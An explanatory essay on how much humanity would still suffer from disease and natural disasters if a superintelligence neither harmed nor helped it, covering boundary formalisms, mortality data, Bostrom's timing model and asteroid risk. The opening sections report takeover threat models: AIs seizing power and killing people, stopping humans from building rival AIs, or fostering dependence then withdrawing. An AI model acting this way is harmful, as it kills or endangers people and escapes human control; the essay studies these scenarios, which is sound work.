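# What a humanity left alone by superintelligent AI would still suffer

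## What it means for a superintelligence to leave humanity alone

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. AI safety researchers have long argued about what such a system would do with humanity once people could no longer control it. They have mostly discussed two outcomes, one in which the AI kills everyone and one in which it serves human interests and greatly improves life. A less familiar outcome, between these two, is that the AI pursues its own goals and leaves humanity alone.

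A superintelligence that leaves humanity alone could prevent most human deaths but doesn't. It could design treatments for cancer and heart disease, deflect an asteroid, and stop a nuclear war before the first launch. Instead it neither harms nor helps anyone, and it stays silent when people ask. People keep the Earth, with their farms, hospitals and governments, and go on dying of the same things as before. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, from the standpoint of people already alive, to risky surgery for a condition "that will otherwise prove fatal". If the AI then leaves humanity alone, those people have taken the risk of surgery without being cured.

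### Whether an AI would do it

The hope that a superintelligence would spare humanity rests mainly on how few of its resources that would take. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers AIs that have seized effectively all power and go on to expand their industry across the Earth and beyond. By default that expansion kills everyone, for instance by boiling the oceans. He estimates that working around living humans would slow it, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, which is in line with what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). So an AI with even a very slight wish to keep people alive might accept the delay. Soares uses the word "pseudokindness"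 for a slight concern to satisfy the preferences of weak agents that already exist. Greenblatt thinks such a motive might come out of training, or out of trade with other powerful beings who care what happens to humans. He puts the chance that some small motive exists at about 85 percent, and the chance that it exists and is enough at about 70 percent.

If AIs take over, he still expects about half of all people to die and gives extinction a 25 percent chance, partly because the AIs might kill large numbers of people while seizing power. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the percentages are guesses. They cover only deaths caused by the takeover, not, for example, a fatal stroke thirty years later in a world that the AI has spared.

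Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think even this much luck is unlikely. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, an entry in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that an AI would give up little by leaving people alone, but it would still need a reason to give that up. They do not expect it to run out of uses for what it could take. A person who has enough air does not want more oxygen, but can always use more resources to improve the world. An AI with many goals needs only one that is open-ended in this way to keep wanting more. It might instead have a goal that it can never be quite certain of having achieved, or want to guard something until the end of time against aliens who may never arrive. Even an AI that cared only about painting one car red could keep using energy to check the colour and fortify the garage.

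They compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are endangered because people want the land and timber where they live, and hatred has little to do with it. Humans already have plenty of land, but this doesn't protect the chimpanzees, because humans can keep that land and take the forest too. Similarly, an AI that could mine the asteroids could also mine the Earth, and it would start with the Earth.

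*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for 77 dollars, the same share of his 170 billion. Arnault would not hand over the money just because a stranger pointed out how rich he is, though he might spend it on something he wanted. The analogy works against people who expect an AI to spare the Earth because the solar system is so large, which is the claim Yudkowsky aims it at. It is much weaker against Greenblatt, whose argument starts from an AI that wants, very slightly, to keep people alive.

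Soares describes another motive for the AI to kill people. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. An AI that let people live would therefore have reason to stop them from building a rival.

In another entry, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared slightly about humans would have to care in precisely the right way. An AI with a faint preference for free people getting what they want might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral code of the 2020s for thousands of years. It might keep them but edit them first, much as a human conservationist with enough power might edit the parasites out of a forest. One example comes close to neglect. The AI copies human minds into a computer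 and leaves them to themselves, and the first copies to master the machine rule over the rest until the stars burn out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, because they doubt that events would ever get this far.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI with no motive at all to keep people alive would end up killing them, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources. They disagree about how likely an AI is to end up with a small concern for people that would lead it to spare them, and both sides rely on judgement there. The points they agree on imply that an AI in the hands-off scenario must have some reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, because it could have used that sunlight itself.

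Suppose a superintelligent AI takes nothing that people need, injures no one, and continues to behave this way. How much people would still suffer depends on what counts as leaving them alone, and the most careful attempts to define that use the idea of a boundary.

### Boundaries and Markov blankets

A boundary is the line that separates a person, household or state from what lies outside it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch brought the term into discussions of AI safety, and Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces his examples: a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the digital firewall around a local network, and a national border. A boundary in Critch's sense limits how much things on one side can affect things on the other, or the routes by which they can do so, and he therefore does not count every rule or social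 norm as a boundary.

Such a layer is called a Markov blanket, and all influence between inside and outside must pass through it. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) builds up the idea in steps. A person's state at one moment shapes that person's state at the next, and the same is true of the surroundings. The person and the surroundings also affect each other, but only through what lies between them. A shout reaches the brain through the ear, and a decision gets out through the hands or the voice. If the layer were perfect, someone who knew the complete state of the person and the layer could not forecast the person's next moment any better by also learning about the surroundings.

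Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, turns this into something that one could in principle measure. He divides the world into the inside of a living system, which he calls its viscera (V), the environment (E), and the boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part (P), which the environment mainly controls and which works like perception, and an active part (A), which the viscera mainly control and which works like action. Unwanted inward influence, which he calls infiltration, is then

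I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

with the values for successive moments averaged, or with the largest of them taken. The expression I(X ; Y | Z) stands for how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. A bullet in flight shows what the formula picks out. Complete knowledge of a man's body, skin and senses does not reveal what is about to happen to his chest, while knowledge of the air in front of him does. Infiltration is high, and the boundary has failed. Critch has a matching quantity for leaks in the other direction, exfiltration, which would be high if a device read someone's thoughts through the skull. Both are zero only for a perfect boundary. Real ones leak a little, and for that reason his full definition speaks of an approximate blanket.

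Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to swap DNA. If Bailey's own decision-making keeps working throughout, and Bailey opens up as a result of it, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. A human example, from the discussion beneath Lakin's compilation, is a surgeon who cuts open a consenting patient. (Lakin adds that consent cancels this violation but not every violation.) A boundary violation is therefore an effect forced across such a boundary without the consent of whoever is inside.

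Boundaries also sit inside one another, a person's within a household's within a state's, and they will conflict. A government may block a medicine that a sick citizen would take. Anyone who delivers it anyway has the patient's consent but violates the state's boundary.

### Three policies and four questions

An AI that respected boundaries could still behave in very different ways, and someone who hopes it will leave humanity alone might mean any of three policies.

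Under strict non-interference, the policy in the opening scenario, the AI neither harms people nor helps them, even when they ask.

A night-watchman AI stops people and other AIs from violating boundaries and does little else. The name comes from the minimal state of political theory, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. According to Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) proposed such an AI in 2022, which would ensure "a baseline level of security for its citizens". Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes a later version.

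Under help on request, the AI helps only when people ask, and on their terms. A patient who asks for a cure can have one, and a health ministry that asks for ten million doses can have them. The AI does not contact a neighbour who wants neither.

The policies differ in which rescues they allow. A rescue here means any act that prevents a death or disaster the AI did not cause, from sending astronomers a set of coordinates to disarming a nuclear power. Four questions bring out the differences from one danger to the next.

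- Where does the danger come from? A tumour grows inside the skin, a bullet arrives from another person, and an asteroid comes from nobody. For a night-watchman AI this can decide everything. On Dalrymple's account, as Lakin's compilation quotes it, an AI that only guarded boundaries could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because cancer takes place within the Markov blanket.
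- What would rescue require? Sometimes a single message would do. In other cases the AI would have to make something, go on supplying it for decades, or use force.
- Would the rescue cross a boundary without consent? People who fear an interfering AI have a real complaint wherever the answer is yes. Where it is no, respect for boundaries gives the AI no reason to hold back, and its refusal needs some other explanation.
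- Could people manage alone? If they could solve the problem themselves in fifty years, the AI's absence costs the lives lost in those fifty years. If they could never solve it, the losses have no end date. Some dangers leave no second attempt at all.

The answer to the last question depends heavily on what people keep. They might keep their own science and AI systems that are weaker than the superintelligence but could help them run experiments and search for drugs. Or they might keep the science but lose the AI, most likely because the superintelligence would not risk a rival. Research hospitals would exist in either case, but without AI they may find a given cure decades later.

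People left alone might also keep much less than they had at the start. A commenter on Lakin's compilation describes an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people no longer know how to run a civilisation, and then stops maintaining the machines. The AI forces nothing across anyone's skin or border, but people die out because they cannot feed themselves. The commenter calls this evil and takes it as proof that respect for boundaries cannot be the whole of ethics. Lakin replies that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a boundary violation. This reply does not obviously cover an AI that made itself indispensable without promising anything. An AI that withdrew after a century of running people's power stations would leave them in far greater danger than one that had never come near them, even if both followed the same policy of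 strict non-interference from today onward.

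## Disease and ageing

Disease killed about 55 million of the 60 million people who died in 2023. If a superintelligence left humanity alone, people would keep dying of the same diseases until their own scientists and health services learned to prevent them. Health services could already prevent millions of these deaths with vaccines, drugs and clean water. They can only postpone most of the others, because nobody yet knows how to cure dementia, most advanced cancers or ageing.

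### Deaths by cause and age

The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project, estimates how many people die of each cause in each country. Its figures for 2023 appear in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. The right-hand column below shows how much the death rate has changed since 2000, adjusted for the ageing of the world's population.

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Change in death rate since 2000 |
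|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, stroke and other circulatory disease | 19.2 | −33.2% |
| Cancers | 10.4 | −18.9% |
| Injuries, including violence and war | 4.9 | −26.1% |
| Chronic lung disease | 4.2 | −26.4% |
| Diabetes and kidney disease | 3.5 | +8.5% |
| Pneumonia and similar infections | 2.5 | −37.5% |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.2 | +3.7% |
| Disorders of newborn babies | 1.6 | −36.7% |
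| Diarrhoeal disease | 1.1 | −67.2% |
| Tuberculosis | 1.0 | −64.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.8 | −59.9% |
| Malaria | 0.7 | −34.5% |
| All causes | 60.0 | −30.5% |

The table omits smaller causes, so its rows do not add up to the total. Some of the estimates are very rough. Malaria may have killed between 260,000 and 1.26 million people, and dementia between 0.5 and 5.4 million.

About 44.8 million people, three-quarters of the total, died of non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease. Another 10.3 million died of infections, malnutrition, or complications of pregnancy and birth.

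In *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count 4.67 million deaths among children under five and 872,000 among those aged five to fourteen in the same year, so about nine in ten of the people who died were fifteen or older. The average age at death was 63.4, up from 46.8 in 1990. It was 86 for women in Japan and 21.5 for women and girls in Niger, because Niger's population is young and so many of the dead were small children.

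### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Doctors can cure malaria with a few days of tablets and most tuberculosis with a few months of antibiotics. A cheap vaccine prevents measles, which still killed about 144,000 people in 2023. Clean water and rehydration would prevent most deaths from diarrhoea. Hospitals with trained staff and simple equipment save most of the babies who would otherwise die of premature birth or lack of oxygen during delivery.

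The 10.3 million deaths from infection, malnutrition and birth are an upper limit on how many people in this group existing medicine could have saved. Around 100,000 people died of tuberculosis that resists the standard drugs, for example, and some babies are born too early for any hospital to help.

Existing medicine could also postpone many deaths from non-communicable disease. Women who die of coronary heart disease die at 88 on average in Switzerland and at 61 in South Sudan. About half of that 27-year gap arises because Switzerland has an older population. The other 14 years reflect differences in how people live and what care they get. Known risks such as smoking and high blood pressure account for nearly half of all the healthy years that people lose, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025).

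People have rapidly reduced child deaths without a superintelligence. According to *Tracking under-five mortality from 1990 to 2023*, annual deaths of children under five fell from 13 million to 4.8 million over that period. A newborn's risk of dying before the age of five fell from about 94 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000, and on current trends it will drop below 25 in 1,000 by 2035. People left alone could finish this work if they kept their factories, clinics and governments, because they mostly lack money, staff and peace.

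### Deaths that need new science

Progress against cancer is much slower. The death rate has fallen by 19 percent in 23 years, and at that pace it would take about 76 years to halve. The rate for pancreatic cancer has not fallen since 2000. Dementia deaths rose from 934,000 in 2000 to 2.2 million in 2023, almost entirely because more people now live long enough to develop it.

Ageing does not appear in the table because the study assigns each death to a particular disease or injury. But the risk of dying from most of these diseases rises steeply with age. An 80-year-old woman cured of cancer still has an 80-year-old heart, arteries and brain, and one of them will probably fail within a decade or two. Curing diseases one at a time therefore postpones death by much less than one might expect from the number of patients.

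Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at about 40 years. Advanced medicine that added 20 years but left ageing untreated would raise that to 60. If rejuvenation treatments instead kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, mostly from accidents and violence, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom thinks this figure is conservative because a superintelligence could also make accidents and suicide rarer.

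The prospect of curing ageing also raises the number of years lost to each death. The Global Burden of Disease study usually counts the years lost as those a long-lived person of the same age could still expect to live today. By that measure, a newborn who dies loses about 90 years and a person who dies of dementia loses about 12. Compared with life expectancy in a world with rejuvenation, both lose about 1,400 years.

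### The cost of a delay

Suppose human scientists eventually find every cure that a superintelligence could have supplied, but 20 or 50 years later. A rough estimate of the lives lost during that delay requires several assumptions.

- The superintelligence could supply the cures now, including a treatment for ageing.
- The cures prevent every death from disease and no deaths from injury.
- They take equally long to reach patients whoever invents them. If distribution takes ten years in both cases, the gap between the two remains 20 or 50 years.
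- Nobody whom the cures save dies of something else in the meantime.
- Without the cures, disease goes on killing 55.2 million people a year, as it did in 2023.

About 164,000 people die each day, 151,000 of them from disease. At that rate, disease would kill about 1.1 billion people during a 20-year delay and about 2.8 billion during a 50-year delay. Covid-19 killed 18 million people between 2020 and 2023, roughly the number that all diseases together kill in four months.

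The last assumption is the easiest to vary. Total deaths grew by about 0.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2023 as the population grew and aged, and deaths from disease might grow at that rate. Alternatively, human medicine might improve so that deaths from disease fall by the same number each year and reach zero when the last cure arrives.

| Deaths from disease during the delay | Lives lost in 20 years | Lives lost in 50 years |
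|---|---|---|
| Fall steadily to zero | 0.55 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Stay at the 2023 level | 1.1 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Grow by 0.7 percent a year | 1.2 billion | 3.3 billion |

A superintelligence that cured only cancer and dementia would spare 12.7 million people a year from those diseases, or about 250 million over 20 years. Many of them would soon die of something else, so the gain in years of life would be far smaller than the table implies.

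Bostrom's figure for mortality without ageing, one death per 1,400 people a year, provides a check on the method. At that rate, a world of 8.1 billion would have about 5.8 million deaths a year instead of 60 million. That is about 54 million fewer deaths, close to the reduction of 55.2 million assumed here.

None of this helps determine how long the delay would be, but even a five-year delay would lead to about 280 million deaths.

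### Bostrom's model

Bostrom uses the same deaths, which he puts at 170,000 a day, to ask when people should build a superintelligence. He begins with a choice between launching one now and never doing so. Launching carries a probability x that everyone dies at once. If they survive, they can expect 1,400 more years instead of 40, so launching raises their life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

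which holds for any x below about 97 percent. Where medicine adds only 20 years, the limit drops to 33 percent. He also gives a general form that allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are how good a year of life is before and after. The gamble breaks even on life expectancy at 97 percent. Bostrom does not present this figure as a recommendation.

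In practice people could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Some of them would die during the wait, and Bostrom's next model finds the delay that gives those now alive the most expected years. If the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks by a fraction g each year, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, by which time the risk is 19 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent and the same rate of decline, the best wait is only eight months. The best wait is also short when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and often when it is very slow, because people gain little by waiting.

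Later versions of the model give less weight to distant years, account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In most of them, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, since they have less time to wait.

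These results depend on counting only the interests of people who already exist. The model gives no weight to the later generations that human extinction would prevent from living. Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper that he would not argue that this is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI in *Full speed ahead*, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

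The model has another gap that matters more for an AI that leaves people alone. A launch in it either kills everyone or cures everyone, whereas a hands-off AI does neither. To include that possibility, let s be the chance that an AI which spares people also cures them. If it spares them and does nothing more, they keep the 40 years they already had. Launching then raises life expectancy only if

(1 − x) × [1,400s + 40(1 − s)] > 40

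If every AI that spared humanity would also help it (s = 1), the limit on the risk of extinction, x, is Bostrom's 97 percent. If only one in ten would help, the limit is still 77 percent, because 1,400 years of life is such a large gain. At one in a hundred, it falls to 25 percent. If none would help, any risk of extinction makes launching worse than not launching, since people can only die sooner or stay as they were.

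Bostrom suggests at one point that people might tolerate even a 100 percent chance of a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from theirs, because it is far from certain that such an AI would kill everyone. By his own arithmetic, this is justified only if some of the misaligned AIs that spared people also gave them medicine for disease and ageing.

### What people could do with weaker AI

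If people kept AI systems below the level of superintelligence, they might need less than 50 years. Researchers already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins and propose candidate drugs. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would cut death rates quickly, because most new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world.

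Trials of treatments for ageing might be especially slow. Doctors can see within weeks whether an antibiotic clears an infection, but they may have to follow patients for decades to learn whether a drug lets them live to 120. Researchers could shorten the wait if they found an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicted how long a patient would live. Weaker AI might help them find one. A superintelligence might understand the body well enough to need far smaller trials, though people would have to trust its predictions before skipping any trials.

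Bostrom allows that weaker AI, or research without AI, could produce an effective treatment for ageing. He thinks this is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. Such a treatment would greatly reduce people's need for superintelligence. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer AI with a smaller risk of dying than people face today over a ten-year wait.

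The 20-year delay in the calculation could represent a humanity that keeps capable AI, and the 50-year delay one that loses it. Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good grounds for choosing either. The estimates for tuberculosis and childhood disease are better supported, because treatments already exist and people can see how fast deaths are falling.

### Cancer, malaria and the boundary

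Whether an AI could help without intruding depends partly on where a disease comes from. David Dalrymple remarked that an AI that guards boundaries could stop violence and pandemics, but probably not cancer. The remark was part of a plan to make powerful AI safe without first teaching it everything people value. He hoped a fairly short list of conditions would be enough to rule out catastrophe, much as a listener who knows nothing about music can protect her hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. He thought respect for boundaries could supply much of the list.

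An AI with this limited goal would not prevent some deaths. It would have to breach the boundary it was meant to protect in order to destroy a tumour without being asked. Dalrymple was describing the limits of a safety rule, and the remark does not imply that deaths from cancer matter less.

Malaria begins when a mosquito pierces the skin and injects a parasite, which multiplies in the liver and then invades the blood. This is a clear case of infiltration by Critch's measure, because someone who knew what the mosquito was carrying could predict the state of the victim's liver better than someone who knew only the victim. Tuberculosis, measles and HIV also enter the body from outside.

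A guardian AI might stop only what people and other AIs do to one another. It would then prevent murder and war, which killed about 600,000 people in 2023, or 1 percent of all deaths. It could also stop a deliberately released engineered pandemic, which may be what Dalrymple had in mind. But it would ignore malaria and natural pandemics.

If the AI instead stopped anything harmful from getting in, it would have to stop every ordinary infection as well as natural pandemics. Infectious diseases killed about 8.2 million people in 2023. It is hard to see why an AI should protect people from a new virus and do nothing about tuberculosis, which also passes from one person's lungs to another's and kills a million people every year.

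Some cancers come from infections. A sexually transmitted virus causes nearly all cervical cancer, and hepatitis viruses cause many liver cancers. Together these cancers killed about 710,000 people in 2023, around 7 percent of all cancer deaths. An AI that kept the viruses out could have prevented most of these deaths. But the virus may have entered decades before a doctor finds the tumour, and by then the AI would face the same obstacle as with any other cancer.

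Keeping infections out could be intrusive. To stop tuberculosis from spreading, an AI might have to filter the air in every crowded room or confine people who are coughing. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple's exchange with Chris Lakin, asks how much of a toxin one person may pass to another before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in ordinary breath is acceptable. The same question applies to exhaled bacteria. Treating an infected person who wants treatment would often interfere with people less than guarding everyone around them.

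In the same exchange, Lakin suggests that clean water and clean air would need separate rules, since they do not obviously lie within any boundary the AI protects. Dalrymple agrees. Clean water alone would prevent many of the 1.1 million deaths from diarrhoea, so even this deliberately narrow safety plan would include some public health.

### Surgery and published cures

A patient can also consent to treatment that enters the body, such as surgery to remove a tumour. Dalrymple warns that an "overzealous boundary-protector" would see only a knife about to enter a body and would stop the surgeon. People would then die of cancers that human surgeons could have removed, leaving them worse off than if the AI had never existed. The same mistake would block vaccinations, blood transfusions and insulin injections.

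Critch's formula for infiltration does not by itself avoid this mistake. An anaesthetised patient has no control over the scalpel, and the blade's movement predicts the next state of their abdomen much as it would in a stabbing. The difference is that the patient was told beforehand what the operation involved and agreed to it. Dalrymple therefore looks to a fuller idea of Critch's, which he calls boundary protocols, that would cover how people open their boundaries to one another. He considers it strictly better than his own version but does not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

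If an AI may treat people who consent, much of the contrast between cancer and malaria disappears. A patient who asks for a cancer drug permits the AI to cross the boundary, just as a patient who asks for malaria tablets does. Dalrymple's limit then applies only to an AI that treats people uninvited. Consent is harder to obtain from a newborn or a man with advanced dementia. Hospitals let a parent or another representative decide for such patients, and an AI that gave help on request could do the same. Like hospitals, it would have to decide what to do when a parent refuses.

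A published cure would intrude even less than surgery. Suppose the AI posts the design of a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease, with instructions for making it. A chemist decides to try it, her company tests the drug, a regulator approves it and a patient chooses to take it. The AI influences people only through what they read and decide, which is how a healthy boundary is supposed to work, and anyone who distrusts the drug can refuse it. By Critch's definition, this is not infiltration, regardless of whether the disease began inside or outside the body.

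Publication might still violate a boundary in some cases. A superintelligence could write so persuasively that readers stopped weighing the matter for themselves, although it could hardly do so with a plain chemical formula. An AI that broke through a government's ban on foreign medical research would violate the state's boundary, as a smuggler of banned medicine would, but it could avoid this by publishing only where governments allow it. Some medical knowledge could also help people make weapons, though this danger is far greater for knowledge that could be used to engineer pandemics than for a drug for Alzheimer's disease. None of these cases would justify withholding every cure from everyone.

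Publishing new treatments would most help people with diseases that have no effective treatment, such as dementia and pancreatic cancer, provided they lived near a hospital that could obtain the new one. It might do very little for a child with malaria in a village without a clinic. Manufacturers have known how to make malaria drugs and measles vaccines for decades, yet hundreds of thousands of people still die of these diseases every year. To save that child, the AI would have to do more than publish. It could design something much cheaper and easier to deliver or, if a health ministry asked, make the medicine and bring it to the village itself.

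## Asteroids, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions

Earthquakes, floods, storms and other natural disasters kill fewer people in an average year than disease kills in ten hours. They cause roughly 40,000 to 60,000 deaths a year, about one death in a thousand.

The annual toll varies widely around this average. In a quiet year it may be close to 10,000, while the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 alone killed about 228,000 people. The records are too short to include the rarest disasters. No large asteroid has hit Earth since people began to keep records, and the last eruption big enough to spoil harvests around the world was in 1815.

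A superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths with much less effort than curing cancer would take. People can escape a tsunami on foot or deflect an asteroid if they know early enough that it is coming.

### How astronomers calculate the risk of an impact

Astronomers can predict where an asteroid will be decades from now if they know its orbit precisely, but for a newly discovered one they have only a few nights of slightly inexact measurements.

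NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California explains in *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021) how its software estimates the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The software finds the orbit that best fits the asteroid's measured positions, along with many slightly different orbits that fit them nearly as well. It then simulates these "virtual asteroids" for a century ahead and checks whether any hit the Earth. If 30 in every 1,000 equally likely versions do, the impact probability is 3 percent.

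The laboratory's first program, Sentry, tested points along a single line through the cloud. Its successor, Sentry-II, picks thousands of points at random from the whole cloud, so it finds possible impacts that Sentry could miss, with odds as low as a few in ten million. It also accounts for the effect of sunlight. The Sun warms one side of a spinning asteroid, and that side gives off the heat after it has turned away, which pushes the asteroid very slightly. The push is negligible over a few months but can move an asteroid a long way over a century.

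### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026), astronomers announced the object within 12 hours, and the monitoring centres immediately identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. By the end of January the probability of impact had passed 1 percent, and on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official impact notification.

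The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose for three weeks. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), it peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest figure the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations lowered it to 1.5 percent the next day, 0.28 percent the day after that, and 0.004 percent within the week.

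The estimated probability of an impact can rise as measurements improve, even though the asteroid has not changed course. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross the Earth's orbit somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide and covers 1.3 percent of the line, so the probability of an impact is 1.3 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth still lies on it, the probability rises to 3.2 percent. If they shorten it again to 100,000 kilometres, the probability rises to about 13 percent if the Earth is still on the line and drops to zero if it is not. The European Space Agency (2025) gave the same explanation on the day its own estimate reached 2.8 percent. If such estimates are reliable, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3 percent will miss.

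As the danger to the Earth disappeared, the asteroid's range of possible positions in 2032 shifted towards the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact rose to 4.3 percent and stayed there, because the asteroid had become too faint for ground-based telescopes to see before 2028. In February 2026 astronomers used two narrow opportunities to photograph it with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) used those images to reduce the uncertainty about its position in 2032 from 23,000 kilometres to 720. The paper found that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and it ruled out any impact on the Earth over the next 100 years.

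If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had hit a city, it would have struck with the force of several atomic bombs, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). People had almost eight years' notice, but if the threat had been real, they might have remained unsure of it for several of those years while the asteroid was out of sight.

A superintelligence could shorten that wait with a single message. In late 2004 the much larger asteroid Apophis had an impact probability of almost 3 percent. The alarm ended after a few days, when astronomers found the asteroid in archived images taken three months before its discovery. An AI that searched the archives could tell astronomers which photograph to look at, and they could check the answer themselves.

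### How often asteroids hit, and how many people have found

Small asteroids are far more common than large ones and much harder to find. The table gives rough figures like those NASA's planetary defence office uses.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Share already found | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | 100 years | Under 1% | Explodes in the air, breaks windows, injures people |
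| 140 metres | 20,000 years | Somewhat under half | Devastates a region |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | About 95% | Disrupts the climate worldwide |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years or more | Probably all | Mass extinction |

Finding an asteroid lowers the risk even if nobody ever deflects one. On average, asteroids a kilometre or more across hit the Earth about once in 7,000 centuries. But astronomers have found about 95 percent of them, and none of those is on course to hit in the next hundred years. Only the other 5 percent can cause a surprise, so the chance for this century is closer to 1 in 140,000. For asteroids of 140 metres or more, the same reasoning reduces the chance from 1 in 200 to a little under 1 in 300. (Comets from the outer solar system are a separate and smaller danger, and may give only a year or so of warning.)

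People are likely to find most of the rest without help. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch no earlier than September 2027, should greatly increase the rate of discovery. De Wit and colleagues expect tracking to become the new bottleneck. The telescopes will find many objects only tens of metres wide, which fade from view soon after discovery, and astronomers may not have enough large telescopes to track them all.

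### What the DART test showed

People have tried to deflect an asteroid once. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a 580-kilogram spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide, at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and astronomers chose the pair because they could measure the effect from Earth by timing the orbit. Neither asteroid was a danger to anyone.

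Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. The crash shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one, according to ESA's *Hera approaches Dimorphos* (2024). The mission's goal was a change of 73 seconds.

The size of the push follows from a simple formula:

Δv = β × mU / M

Here Δv is the change in the asteroid's speed, m and U are the mass and speed of the spacecraft, and M is the mass of the asteroid. The factor β accounts for the extra push the asteroid gets from recoil when the crash throws rock backwards into space. If no rock escaped, β would be 1. *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng et al., 2023) reports that Dimorphos changed speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second and that β was between 2.2 and 4.9. The estimate of β could not be more exact because nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos.

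Changing an asteroid's speed by a few millimetres per second can be enough to make it miss Earth if the change comes early. A push along its direction of travel changes how long each orbit takes, so its arrival time shifts a little further with every orbit. After a time t, a change in speed of Δv puts the asteroid roughly 3 × Δv × t from where it would have been. Moving it by one Earth radius takes a change of nearly 7 millimetres per second with ten years left, and ten times that with one year left.

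These two formulas give an idea of what a spacecraft like DART could do to asteroids of other sizes. The estimates below assume the same density and β as for Dimorphos.

| Diameter of asteroid | Change in speed (mm per second) | Time needed to shift it by one Earth radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 43 | 1.6 years |
| 151 metres | 2.7 | 25 years |
| 300 metres | 0.34 | 200 years |
| 1 kilometre | 0.009 | 7,000 years |

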